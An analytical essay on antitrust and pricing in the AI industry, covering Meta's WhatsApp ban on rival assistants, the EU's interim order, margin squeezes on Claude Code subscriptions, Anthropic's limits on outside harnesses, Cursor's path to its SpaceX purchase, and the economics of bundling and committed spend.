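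There is much stronger evidence of copying by large numbers of fake accounts than by OpenAI. Anthropic publicly complained that OpenAI had used Claude Code, but did not publicly say that OpenAI had trained a model on the results. Losing Claude probably had little effect on OpenAI's costs, because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own models. OpenAI lost a coding tool for its staff and a convenient way to compare products.

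The wording of the terms matters more to independent tool makers. A ban on training competing models would deal with distillation, but a ban on building any "competing product or service" could also cover a coding tool that competes with Claude Code, even if its maker never trained a model. Anthropic has supplied many such tools, so it evidently does not apply the clause that broadly. But this leaves tool makers dependent on Anthropic's goodwill, and their investors may ask what happens if the policy changes.

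### AI assistants on WhatsApp

Meta's dispute with rival assistants concerns access to users rather than to a model. Companies such as travel agents use WhatsApp's business API to exchange messages with customers. Until January 2026, WhatsApp users could also chat in the app with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and the smaller Luzia and Poke.

On 15 October 2025 Meta banned rival AI assistants from WhatsApp's API. The ban covered firms whose main product was AI, so a shop could still use AI to answer its own customers. It applied to new assistants immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). After that date only Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained.

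Meta had little to lose from the ban because the assistants had paid no fee for access, so u was about zero. Any user who moved to Meta AI was a gain. Meta argued that technical pressures justified the ban. If the assistants' traffic did cost it money, u was negative, and Meta would have benefited even if nobody had moved. The ban would therefore have made sense whether Meta wanted to exclude rivals or to stop subsidising them.

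The fee that Meta introduced on 4 March 2026 is more revealing, because a company worried only about its costs could charge enough to cover them. According to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026), Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain but gave no details. If Meta charged an illustrative 5 cents per reply, an assistant that sends a user 20 replies a day would owe it €30 a month for that user, more than a standard subscription to most assistants. Judging whether Meta was recovering its costs or keeping rivals out would require comparing the real fee with the cost of carrying the messages.

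Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, acted first. It had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta abused its position through tying, by building Meta AI into WhatsApp, and it added the new terms to the case in November. On 24 December it announced an order suspending the terms in Italy while the investigation continued (AGCM, *A576*, 2025). Brazil's competition authority also ordered a suspension in January 2026.

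The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025, which excluded Italy until April 2026. Meta offered one month of free access in May, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before the ban. It found "at first sight" that WhatsApp was dominant in consumer messaging and that the fee had the same practical effect as the earlier ban, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

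Before this order, the Commission had issued an interim order only once since 2004, against Broadcom in 2019. Ribera (2026) said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the new order lasts until the final decision or June 2029, whichever comes first, and that without it the market could tip before the investigation ended. Meta replied that the Commission was letting some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay for it.

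The AGCM closed its case in June 2026 because it lost jurisdiction when the Commission extended its own investigation to Italy, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta*. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The Commission published the full decision on 20 October. In it, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fees restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

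The Commission runs a real risk of losing the appeal. According to Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, when the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health in 2001, the court suspended them within months and the Commission later withdrew them. Meta can also reasonably argue that rivals don't need WhatsApp, because people can reach ChatGPT through its own app. That argument is weaker for a small assistant that few people would download.

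### When the law requires a company to supply a rival

American law rarely forces a company to deal with its competitors. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of a rival phone company complained that Verizon had given rivals poor access to its local network. The Supreme Court rejected the antitrust claim, reasoning that forced sharing could discourage investment and that courts are badly placed to set prices and terms. A telecommunications statute already required Verizon to share, but the Court held that the statute did not create a duty under antitrust law.

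The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell that owner its tickets even at full retail price. The Court in *Trinko* placed this case "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. It stressed that the company had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement, and so seemed willing to lose money to weaken a rival.

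A federal court applied these rules to a software interface in 2021. The FTC complained that Facebook withheld its API from apps that competed with it. Judge James Boasberg held that a general policy of refusing competitors was lawful. He left open whether cutting off particular apps that already had access might be unlawful, but the cutoffs happened in 2013, too long ago to support the order the FTC wanted.

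European law is more open to such claims. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company must give access only if refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the firm that asks, the refusal has no objective justification, and the access is indispensable. The small publisher could use the post, shops and kiosks instead, which counted as substitutes despite being less convenient. Being too small to afford its own network did not make access indispensable either.

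The Court relaxed this test in its *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025. Google had refused to make its in-car system work with the energy company Enel's app for finding and booking charging points. The Court held that a dominant company may have to give access even if a platform is not indispensable, provided it developed the platform "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it" (quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*). It is enough that access would make the rival's product more attractive to consumers. The company can still refuse if access would threaten security or be technically impossible, and it can charge a fair price for the work that access requires.

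Lawyers disagree about which European test will decide the WhatsApp case. Steptoe expects the final decision to depend on whether access is indispensable, though it notes that the standard is lower when a company withdraws access it had already given. Wolters Kluwer published an analysis arguing that *Android Auto* already prohibits the ban. The Commission describes the API as infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties", which closely follows *Android Auto*, so it will probably try to avoid the stricter indispensability test.

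The table sets out what a tool maker would have to show if it sued a model company that had cut it off.

| | *Trinko* and *Aspen Skiing* (US) | *Bronner* (EU) | *Android Auto* (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | The model company has a monopoly or is dangerously close to one | The model company is dominant | The model company is dominant |
| Need for the model | Need alone does not create a duty to supply | No workable substitute exists, and building one on a similar scale would not be economic | The model makes the tool more attractive to customers |
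| Conduct and effect | The company ended a profitable relationship and gave up profit to weaken competition | Refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the tool maker | The company built the API for outside firms, and its refusal can harm competition |
| Likely defence | Scarce capacity, security or copying | The same, if objectively justified | Security, technical impossibility or possibly scarce capacity |

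Proving market power would be the first obstacle in each case. Several labs sell comparable models, so a tool maker would have to show that one company's models are a separate market, for example because customers would keep buying them after a lasting price rise of 5–10%. A temporary lead in coding would probably not be enough.

Windsurf would have had some evidence for a US antitrust claim. It had an existing relationship with Anthropic, and Mohan said it was willing to pay for full capacity. But if other customers wanted the same capacity at the same price, Anthropic gave up no profit by refusing Windsurf, so the comparison with *Aspen Skiing* fails. A European claim would probably have failed under *Bronner* because Gemini and other models were available.

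*Android Auto* would suit a tool maker better, because model companies build their APIs for outside firms. It is less clear how far the judgment applies to a service that uses scarce chips for every request. Supplying a busy coding tool can slow the service for everyone else, whereas adding an app to an in-car system does not affect the other apps. A court might accept that as a reason to ration access, but it would probably ask why the supplier rationed one customer and not that customer's competitors.

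## When a supplier's own product undercuts its wholesale price

A model company can prevent a competing tool maker from making a profit while still supplying it. If the model company sells its own tool for less than the tool maker pays for the model, the tool maker loses money on every customer it wins at the same price. Economists and lawyers call this a margin squeeze. The supplier can cause one by raising its wholesale price or lowering its retail price, and it keeps earning money from the rival, which it would not do if it closed the rival's account.

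### The test

A retail price passes the margin-squeeze test if

P ≥ w + c

Here P is the supplier's retail price, w is what a rival pays the supplier for the input to one unit of the product, and c is an efficient rival's other costs, such as programmers and customer support. A rival is usually considered efficient if it does this work as cheaply as the supplier does. If w is 60 and c is 10, P has to be at least 70. A rival that spends 25 on work that costs the supplier 10 will lose money even if P is 80, but the supplier has not squeezed it.

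Predatory pricing means selling below cost to drive out competitors. The test for it replaces w with the supplier's cost of making the input. If that cost is 20, only a retail price below 30 is below cost. At any price between 30 and 70, the supplier makes money on each sale and an equally efficient rival loses money.

Such a price may be good for buyers. In the earlier example of double marginalisation, a merged company sold at 60 where two separate firms would have charged 80. If the merged company also keeps its wholesale price at 60, an independent retailer that tries to match its retail price has nothing left to cover its own costs, so the price cut that saves buyers 20 also eliminates the retailer. Buyers could still lose in the end if, for instance, the price goes back up or the retailer would have made a better product.

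### What a $200 plan costs to supply

Anthropic sells Claude Code to individuals through flat monthly plans at $20, $100 and $200, which also cover its other Claude apps. In March 2026 Forbes published two estimates of how many dollars' worth of computing a subscriber to the $200 plan could use in a month. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*, an internal analysis by Cursor put the figure for 2025 at up to $2,000, and a person who had seen other analyses put the current figure at about $5,000.

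If Anthropic really spent $5,000 a month to serve a $200-a-month subscriber, it would be selling the plan far below cost. The blogger Martin Alderson replied that the $5,000 was almost certainly the API list price of the tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. On OpenRouter, the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 397B cost $0.39 and $2.34, and Kimi K2.5 cost $0.45 and $2.25. Hosts have to pay for chips out of these prices, so Alderson put the true cost of serving Opus at about a tenth of its list price. On that estimate, the heaviest subscribers cost Anthropic about $500 a month each, and it loses about $300 a month on each.

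Alderson's estimate assumes that Opus is about as large as the open models, but Anthropic does not publish its size. The share prospectus allows a rough check. Downing reported an estimate that serving customers cost less than about 18% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Customers seldom pay more than list price, so serving them should also cost less than 18% of the tokens' list price. At that rate, the heaviest subscribers would cost Anthropic under $900 a month to serve. They are unprofitable by either method, but this one puts the monthly loss at a few hundred dollars rather than $4,800.

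If the true cost is a tenth of list price, a $200 plan covers the computing for $2,000 of tokens at list price. If it is 18%, the plan covers about $1,100. A tool maker that sells the same plan but pays list price starts to lose money at $200, or sooner once it counts its own costs. Anthropic therefore profits from many subscribers on whom the tool maker would lose money. Amplifying's *Claude Code* cites tests in which Claude Code, running Opus 4.8 at its highest effort, used $4.62 of tokens per task on average. At that rate, a subscriber would reach $200 after 43 tasks, or about two per working day. At medium effort, the cost was $1.60 per task, so reaching $200 would take 125 tasks.

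A shortage of chips makes the true cost harder to estimate. If Anthropic could have sold the same capacity to API customers at list price, serving a heavy subscriber costs it up to $5,000 in lost sales. Forbes's figure would then be right as a measure of lost sales, but not of what Anthropic spends.

### Average users and heavy users

The test gives a different result for a typical subscriber. Alderson multiplied Anthropic's figure of $6 a day for the average developer by 30 to get $180 a month. A rival paying list price would have $20 of the $200 left for everything else.

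That $180 is probably too high for the period it describes. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gave the $6 figure and equated it with about $50–60 a month, presumably because few developers use the tool every day. Usage has since grown, and Anthropic now reports an average of $13 per active day and $150–250 a month, with 90% of users staying below $30 per active day.

Both sets of figures describe organisations that pay by the token. People on flat plans probably use more, because an extra request costs them nothing until they reach a limit. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that he had used $1,200 of tokens in 30 days on Anthropic's $100 plan, and he calls himself only a moderately heavy user. The prospectus also shows that usage is uneven. According to Amplifying, among business customers' staff,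 those who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026, while the top 5% of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much, or up to roughly $1,500.

The table applies these figures to a $200 plan. It leaves out the seller's other costs, so the figure in the third column must be somewhat above zero for a rival to break even.

| User | Tokens per month at list price | Left for a rival that pays list price | Left for Anthropic if true cost is a tenth |
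|---|---|---|---|
| Average, July 2025 | $50–60 | $140–150 | About $195 |
| Alderson's average | $180 | $20 | $182 |
| Average, current guidance | $150–250 | Between $50 and a loss of $50 | $175–185 |
| Top 5% in businesses | Up to about $1,500 | Loss of up to $1,300 | At least $50 |
| Heaviest, according to Forbes | $5,000 | Loss of $4,800 | Loss of $300 |

Rivals faced no squeeze at the 2025 average. Whether they face one at the current average depends on where their customers fall in the range, and the squeeze is severe for rivals whose customers are heavy users.

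A few heavy users can make a subscription unprofitable overall. If 95 of every 100 subscribers use $100 of tokens a month and five use $5,000, the average is $345. A rival charging $200 a month would make money on 95% of these subscribers but lose an average of $145 per subscriber overall. Anthropic would spend $34.50 per subscriber on computing for the same usage.

The rival's customers are also likely to be heavier users than Anthropic's. Anthropic limits each subscriber's usage in each five-hour window and each week, and people who reach those limits have the most reason to buy a second plan elsewhere. Light users can take Anthropic's $20 plan. If heavy users make up 10% of the rival's subscribers instead of 5%, its average token bill per subscriber rises from $345 to $590. The rival can protect itself by charging per token, but heavy users then have a good reason to stay on Anthropic's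 flat plan.

### Discounts and company plans

Large buyers may pay less than list price. Anthropic's guidance mentions contracted discounts without giving their size, and Alderson assumes that Cursor paid list price or close to it. A rival with $20 of other costs per subscriber would need a 28% discount to break even on a user who uses $250 of tokens. It would need more than 96% for the $5,000 user, which no ordinary volume deal would provide.

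Sacra's *Anthropic* lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, 20% less than Opus 4.6. But Willison found that Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, divides text into more tokens, making the same work about 40% more expensive than on Opus 4.6. If Opus 5.5 divides text the same way, a rival pays about 12% more for the same work than it did with Opus 4.6, despite the lower price per token.

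Tool makers selling to large companies mostly no longer face this squeeze. Anthropic used to include a working day's typical usage in the price of each enterprise seat. It now charges $20 a month per seat plus API prices for all usage, and existing customers move to these terms as they renew. An employee who uses $250 of tokens costs the employer $270. A tool maker could buy the same tokens at list price, charge $270 and have $20 left for its own work. That margin is thin, but it does not disappear when the employee uses more.

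The remaining price squeeze comes from flat-rate plans. Sacra reports that all subscriptions, including those of people who never write code, brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Subscribers probably account for a larger share of usage, since they pay less per token.

The company's overall finances give little support to the idea that it sells everything below cost. By the second quarter of 2026, it took in $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing, according to Tully. Profits from its API could still be covering losses on some plans.

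### The dispute over outside harnesses

A harness maker can avoid the price squeeze if its users bring their own Claude subscriptions. It then buys no tokens and only has to charge enough to cover its own work. OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, sent Anthropic's servers the same identifying data as Claude Code, so subscribers could use it on a flat plan instead of paying API prices.

In January 2026 Anthropic tightened its safeguards to block outside programs that posed as its own, VentureBeat reported, citing Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code. The new filters also banned some accounts by mistake, which Anthropic later restored. Shihipar's main reason for the block was that outside harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic could not diagnose, and that users then blamed the model. Programmers who discussed the block mostly suspected that the motive was cost, because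 an agent that works through the night uses far more tokens than a person typing requests.

OpenCode responded with its own $200 plan, for which it reportedly bought access to Claude through a business API. OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, said that OpenAI would let subscribers to Codex, its coding tool, use their plans inside OpenCode.

Under the next rule, from 4 April, Anthropic's subscriptions no longer covered use through OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run around the clock. The company said it would soon extend the rule to all outside harnesses. In an email that firloop posted in *Tell HN*, Anthropic told subscribers they could keep using OpenClaw with their Claude accounts but had to pay for it separately. It offered them a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription, up to 30% off prepaid usage, and refunds.

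This time Anthropic cited capacity, saying in its email that outside harnesses put "an outsized strain on our systems". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026). Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and by then worked at OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own product and then locking out the open-source version.

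The capacity argument is plausible, because the price of a flat plan assumes that most people leave much of their allowance unused, and an agent running around the clock may use most of it. Some subscribers in firloop's thread replied that the five-hour and weekly limits already capped everyone's use, and that Anthropic's own scheduling commands could exhaust an allowance just as fully. This is a good objection, because Anthropic could have lowered the limits for all heavy users. It instead based the rule on the harness, so light users of OpenClaw had to pay extra while heavy users of Claude Code did not.

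Some evidence suggests that outside harnesses also cost more for the same work. Steinberger said the latest version of OpenClaw used cached text more efficiently. Cherny had written those improvements himself. That fits Anthropic's account better than a plan to destroy OpenClaw, but it does not explain why the company exempted its own tools.

On 13 May Anthropic announced a compromise. From 15 June, it would split each subscription into two pools, one for its own tools and the other, a monthly credit, for outside harnesses and automated use (Zed, 2026). VentureBeat called this a major reversal of the April policy, but many subscribers objected to separate metering, and some said they would move to Codex.

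Anthropic then paused the change on the day it was due to start. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) said on 15 June that outside apps still drew on ordinary subscription limits, so the exclusion announced in April seems to have lapsed. In October Anthropic added monthly API credits to its more expensive plans without changing the subscription limits. According to Amplifying, the $100 plan includes a $100 credit and the $200 plan a $200 credit, but neither credit can pay for interactive work in Claude Code. Subscribers can spend the credit on API use, which should include tools that accept their own API key.

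OpenAI courted the users whom these rules annoyed. Besides cooperating with OpenCode, it continued to support OpenClaw, and in May its chief executive, Sam Altman, offered new business customers two months of free Codex use, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*. OpenAI had more to gain from openness because the programmers who used agents most preferred Claude. But it faces the same costs when agents run all day, and Willison found that in April it too moved its business customers to prices that match its API rates.

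### Cursor

Cursor faced the problem of heavy users a year before OpenClaw did. Its $20 plan used to include 500 requests a month, and a request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two, so a subscriber could make 250 Sonnet requests. At 15 cents each, as in the earlier coding example, those requests would have cost Cursor $37.50, while the subscriber paid $20. A request that set off many rounds of work cost much more.

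On 16 June 2025 Cursor replaced the request limit with $20 of usage at API prices and charged extra above that. Willison (2025), in *Cursor*, reports that the change surprised many customers, who ran up large bills, and that Cursor offered refunds for unexpected usage up to 4 July. Cursor also introduced a $200 plan with 20 times the usage of the $20 plan. These changes passed Anthropic's wholesale price on to the heaviest users, but Cursor still subsidised other customers. In March 2026 its consumer plans still lost money, while its business plans were profitable, according to Forbes.

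Cursor also responded by buying less from its competitor. About 20 researchers developed Composer, a family of coding models, by training open-weight models further on Cursor's own data. Composer 1.5 became the second most popular model on the platform and cost Cursor much less to run than Anthropic's large models. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Cursor says that more than 85% of the model is Cursor's own work, according to Amplifying.

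Open-weight models make it much easier for a tool maker to compete on price. In the tests that Amplifying cites, Kimi K2.6 running in Claude Code's harness cost $0.76 per task, so $200 would pay for about 260 tasks instead of 43. But it scored 50.5 on the test index, compared with 77.2 for Opus 4.8 at its highest effort. Cursor intended its own training to close part of that gap, but Alderson notes that many of its customers specifically wanted Anthropic's models.

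Cursor kept growing despite the squeeze. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million at the start of 2025 to more than $2 billion in February 2026. Claude Code, which launched in February 2025, had reached about $2.5 billion by then. Cursor's growth is weaker evidence that it can withstand the squeeze than it looks, because a company that sells tokens below cost can expect strong demand.

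Anthropic's dependence on Cursor shrank over the same period. Willison cites reporting from August 2025 that Cursor and GitHub Copilot together accounted for $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion in annual revenue. A Cursor employee's estimate that Cursor alone provided 40–50% before Claude Code launched is hard to believe, given how small Cursor's revenue was then. Sacra reports that no single customer provided more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026. By then, Anthropic had less to lose if Cursor switched to other suppliers.

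Cursor is no longer independent. In April 2026 SpaceX obtained the right either to buy it or to pay $10 billion to work with it (Deccan Chronicle, *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race*, 2026). In June the two companies signed a binding all-stock deal at $60 billion (Dina, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*, 2026). The purchase had closed by 14 August, when Cursor (2026) announced that it would use SpaceX's chips to build models that were cheaper to run. Grok 4.6, released on 12 August, was an early product of their joint work.

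Cursor now belongs to a full-stack company and no longer pays an outside developer's markup when customers choose Grok or Composer, but it still pays Anthropic's wholesale price for the Claude usage it sells. The purchase also gave Anthropic the same reason to stop supplying Cursor that it had given for cutting off Windsurf. In January 2026, Anthropic had already blocked staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using Claude through Cursor. But Anthropic has since started renting a great deal of computing capacity from SpaceX, including some at the Colossus data centres where Composer was also trained, so cutting off Cursor would be riskier for it than cutting off Windsurf was.

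It is hard to say how much the squeeze contributed to the sale. Investors received about 30 times Cursor's February revenue, too high a price for a failing firm. But if Cursor had earned a healthy margin on Claude, it would have had less need for its own models and for SpaceX's chips to train them. Smaller tool makers may find it easier to switch suppliers. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product.

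### Margin-squeeze claims in court

American law almost never allows a claim based on the squeeze alone. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), internet providers bought wholesale access to telephone lines from AT&T, which also sold internet service to households. They complained that AT&T's wholesale price was too high and its retail price too low for them to compete. The Supreme Court considered the two prices separately. AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to these firms, so it had no antitrust duty to offer them a good wholesale price. A low retail price is unlawful only if it is predatory. If each price was lawful on its own, the providers had no claim based on the narrow gap between them.

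The Court also worried that a company could protect itself from such lawsuits by raising its retail price, which would restore its rivals' margin but make its customers pay more.

After *linkLine*, a tool maker must prove either that the supplier had a duty to deal with it or that the retail price was predatory. For predatory pricing, *Brooke Group* (1993) requires a price below an appropriate measure of the seller's cost and a dangerous probability that the seller will recover its losses. Anthropic's average user pays up to $200 and costs perhaps $25–45 to serve. A tool maker could base its claim on the heaviest users, but it would have to explain why a court should consider them separately from the plan's other users.

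Counting Anthropic's lost API sales as a cost would help the tool maker's case, but it would be hard to argue. In *United States v. AMR* (2003), an appeals court rejected a cost test that in effect measured whether American Airlines had given up profit. The tool maker would also have to show that Anthropic could raise prices later despite competing coding tools from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX.

European law treats a margin squeeze as an abuse in its own right. Deutsche Telekom charged rivals more for access to its local telephone lines than it charged its own customers for a subscription, and later left a margin too small to cover its own retail costs. The Commission fined it €12.6 million in 2003. Although a German regulator had approved the wholesale prices, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2010 because Deutsche Telekom could have raised its retail prices.

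The Court went further in *TeliaSonera* (2011), a case about broadband in Sweden. It held that a squeeze can be unlawful even if the supplier had no duty to sell the input and rivals could manage without it. Nor does anyone have to prove that the supplier could recover its losses. If the wholesale price is above the retail price, harm to competition is probable. If the margin is positive but too small, the authority has to show that the squeeze is likely to make it harder for rivals to compete. The supplier can defend itself by showing that the benefits to buyers outweigh the harm to competition.

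Under *TeliaSonera*, courts normally use the dominant company's own costs in place of the rival's. A court that extended this logic to customers would assume that the rival attracts the same mix of light and heavy users as Anthropic. It would then not count heavy users' tendency to choose the rival against Anthropic, even though that tendency may be what makes the rival unprofitable. The margin also depends on which products are counted. In *Deutsche Telekom*, the Commission averaged several kinds of telephone subscription. If it averaged Anthropic's flat plans and enterprise seats together, the margin would look better than it does on the $200 plan alone.

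A European tool maker would first have to show that Anthropic is dominant, which is as difficult as in a refusal-to-supply case. Even if the tool maker won, it might not pay less for tokens. If the average subscriber uses $250 of tokens and other costs are $20, Anthropic could pass the test by charging subscribers $270, or by lowering their limits until the average subscriber uses no more than $180 of tokens.

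## Bundles, spending commitments and free gateways

A full-stack company can also hurt an independent gateway or host without changing its wholesale prices. It can bundle a competing product with something its customers already buy, or let them count purchases of it toward an existing spending commitment. Tying is stricter than bundling because it makes one product a condition of buying another. Many customers like these arrangements, so the harm is harder to judge than when a supplier closes an account.

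### Why sellers bundle

Suppose a company sells a model and a gateway to two buyers, and serving an extra customer costs it nothing. The table shows the most each buyer would pay.

| | Model | Gateway | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer A | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Buyer B | 80 | 30 | 110 |

If the company sells the products separately, its best price for the model is 80, which both buyers pay, and its best price for the gateway is 30, which only B pays. It earns 190 in total. If it sells only a bundle at 110, both buyers take it and the company earns 220. The extra 30 comes from A. Of that, 20 is what A used to save by paying 80 for a model worth 100 to it, and 10 is new value, because A now has a gateway.

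George Stigler used this argument in 1963 to explain why film distributors sold films in blocks. The argument depends on buyers wanting different things. If A valued the gateway at 30 and B valued it at 10, separate prices would still earn 190, but the best bundle would earn only 180. In the original example, if each gateway cost 20 to supply, the gain from bundling would fall from 30 to 10, and A would receive a gateway worth half its cost. Software is therefore easier to bundle than services that need staff.

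Now suppose an independent firm offers a gateway that is worth 40 to B. If the full-stack company sells its own gateway separately for 30, B would pay the independent firm up to 40. Once B has the bundle, which includes a gateway worth 30 to B, B will pay the independent firm at most 10 for the improvement. Competition can also lower the independent firm's fee without a bundle, because two sellers of similar gateways would cut their prices towards cost. A lower fee is therefore not enough to show that customers lose.

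Much of an independent gateway's advantage is its access to many suppliers. That access may be very useful to a customer that regularly switches among five developers, but it adds little for one that uses only OpenAI's models.

Google used a bundle of this kind for office software. Until January 2025, a business on Google Workspace's Standard plan paid $12 per user each month and could add the Gemini assistant for another $20. Google then included Gemini in the plan and raised the price to $14. Companies that had been paying for Gemini saved $18 per user each month, while the rest paid $2 more. Because customers on the plan now had Gemini anyway, a rival assistant had to improve on it enough to justify the rival's full price.

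### When a bundle keeps rivals out

Barry Nalebuff showed in *Bundling as an Entry Barrier* (2004) that a bundle can discourage a newcomer that makes only one of the products. Suppose 100 buyers value a model at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 100, and value a gateway at amounts spread the same way but unrelated to the first. A company that sells the products separately charges 50 for each and earns 5,000. If the company did not react to competition, a newcomer with an equally good gateway could charge just under 50 and earn almost 2,500.

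If the company instead sells only a bundle at 82, about 66 buyers take it and the company earns about 5,440. Anyone who buys only the newcomer's gateway must now give up the model. The newcomer's best price is about 30, which earns it only about 1,090. If entering the market costs 1,500, the newcomer stays out.

This works only if buyers cannot get the model alone, but they usually can through an API. The theory fits subscriptions better. ChatGPT Enterprise, for instance, includes a chat assistant, the coding tool Codex and always-on agents called dots, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace*. A firm that makes only a coding tool has to win over customers who may want the rest of the package anyway.

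Michael Whinston's *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1990) considers how a company would change its price after a rival entered. Suppose every buyer values a monopolist's model at 100, the model costs 20 to supply and a gateway costs 10. A monopolist that sells them separately has no reason to sell the gateway for less than 10. If it sells only the bundle, it also loses its profit of 80 on the model whenever a customer chooses a rival's gateway. It would therefore cut the bundle's price almost to 30, the cost of supplying both products, to keep that customer. The buyer would then get a gateway and a model worth 100 for about 30, so a rival would have to pay the buyer about 70 to take its gateway instead. A rival that expects this and has fixed costs to recover will not enter.

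The strategy works only if the monopolist can't easily undo the tie. Once a rival has entered, the monopolist would earn more by selling the model alone at 100, so a bundle that exists only on a price list does little to deter rivals. The monopolist can make the tie more permanent by building the products together. The strategy also makes less sense if the gateway is useless without the model, because a better independent gateway would then let the monopolist charge more for its model. No model company has as complete a monopoly as this example assumes.

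Carlton and Waldman's argument about excluding a future competitor also applies to tying. Suppose a newcomer could earn 40 from a gateway this year and 70 next year from a gateway and its own model. Developing both would cost 100, leaving a profit of 10. If the monopolist ties a gateway to its model this year, the newcomer cannot earn the 40 and would lose 30 overall, so it never develops the model. Venture capital does not solve this, because investors would expect the same loss.

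The tie works only if the newcomer needs the monopolist's customers and has a realistic way to enter the monopolist's market. It is less effective against a gateway, which can still serve customers who use other models. Cursor's data gave it a realistic way to enter the market for models, but a gateway's records of prices and response times are much less useful for training a large model.

In *Platform Envelopment* (2011), Thomas Eisenmann, Geoffrey Parker and Marshall Van Alstyne study businesses that bring two groups together, as a gateway does with developers and model hosts. A new gateway normally has trouble getting started, because developers want many hosts and hosts want many developers. A cloud company that already serves the same developers can avoid this problem by adding a gateway to its existing services.

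This strategy works best when the two businesses share many customers and one company can run both more cheaply than two companies could. If 80% of an independent gateway's customers also use one cloud company, and half of those switch to its gateway, the independent firm loses 40% of its customers. It then has less traffic to use in negotiating discounts and measuring hosts' performance. The cloud company does not need a monopoly for this, so envelopment fits AI better than Whinston's theory does. Envelopment is less effective when customers spread their work over several clouds.

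### One bill and one security review

Bundles also save money. A company that takes on a new supplier has to negotiate a contract, review the supplier's security and process another set of invoices. If this work takes $20,000 of staff time, a gateway that saves the company $15,000 a year takes 16 months to pay for itself. An equally good gateway from an already approved supplier starts saving money immediately. The seller also spends less on finding customers and negotiating with them.

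OpenAI and Amazon cited simpler procurement when they put ChatGPT Enterprise on Amazon's cloud marketplace in November 2026. Newsroom America's *ChatGPT Enterprise Launches in AWS Marketplace* (2026) quotes Matt Yanchyshyn of Amazon, who said companies want AI "without adding new layers of procurement". John Peterson, chief technology officer of the security company Sophos, said that buying through one channel removed a common source of delay. A customer's praise in a seller's announcement is weak evidence of how large the savings are, but slow procurement is a familiar problem in big companies.

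Most of these savings do not require a supplier to bundle its own gateway. Amazon, for example, puts another company's product, ChatGPT Enterprise, on the same bill. The efficiency defence therefore justifies an open marketplace more easily than a bundle of only the supplier's own products. The defence is strongest where products work better together, for example when one set of access rules covers the model, the gateway and the customer's files.

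### Credit that would otherwise expire

Large customers often promise a cloud or model company a minimum amount of spending, called committed spend, in return for a discount. For example, customers pay for Oracle's Universal Credits in advance for at least 12 months and can lose any credits they have not used by the end, according to oracore.dev's *OpenAI and Oracle Universal Credits Enter Enterprise Buying*.

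Suppose a customer has committed to spend $1 million but will use only $800,000 before the contract ends. It can buy another $200,000 of services under the contract at no extra cost. A rival outside the contract might offer the same services for half the price, but the customer would still have to spend another $100,000. It will therefore choose a rival at that price only if the rival's services are worth over $100,000 more to it than those it can get under the contract.

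Earlier in the year, the customer does not know how much credit it will need. If it sees a 40% chance that a dollar of credit will expire, spending that dollar now costs it about 60 cents. The provider's advantage over outside suppliers grows as the deadline approaches, and it disappears if the customer expects to use all the credit.

Unused credit seems to be common in AI contracts. Redress Compliance, a consultancy that helps companies negotiate, advised on 20 to 30 such contracts in 2024 and 2025. In most of them, customers committed to spend 30–60% more in the first year than they actually used. On a commitment of $1 million, that leaves about $230,000 to $375,000 unspent. The average customer probably wastes less, because the consultancy sells help with this problem and its clients may forecast worse than other companies. Most of these customers had also locked in token prices while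 list prices fell by 20–50%, so some were paying up to twice the current price but could not recover their commitment by leaving.

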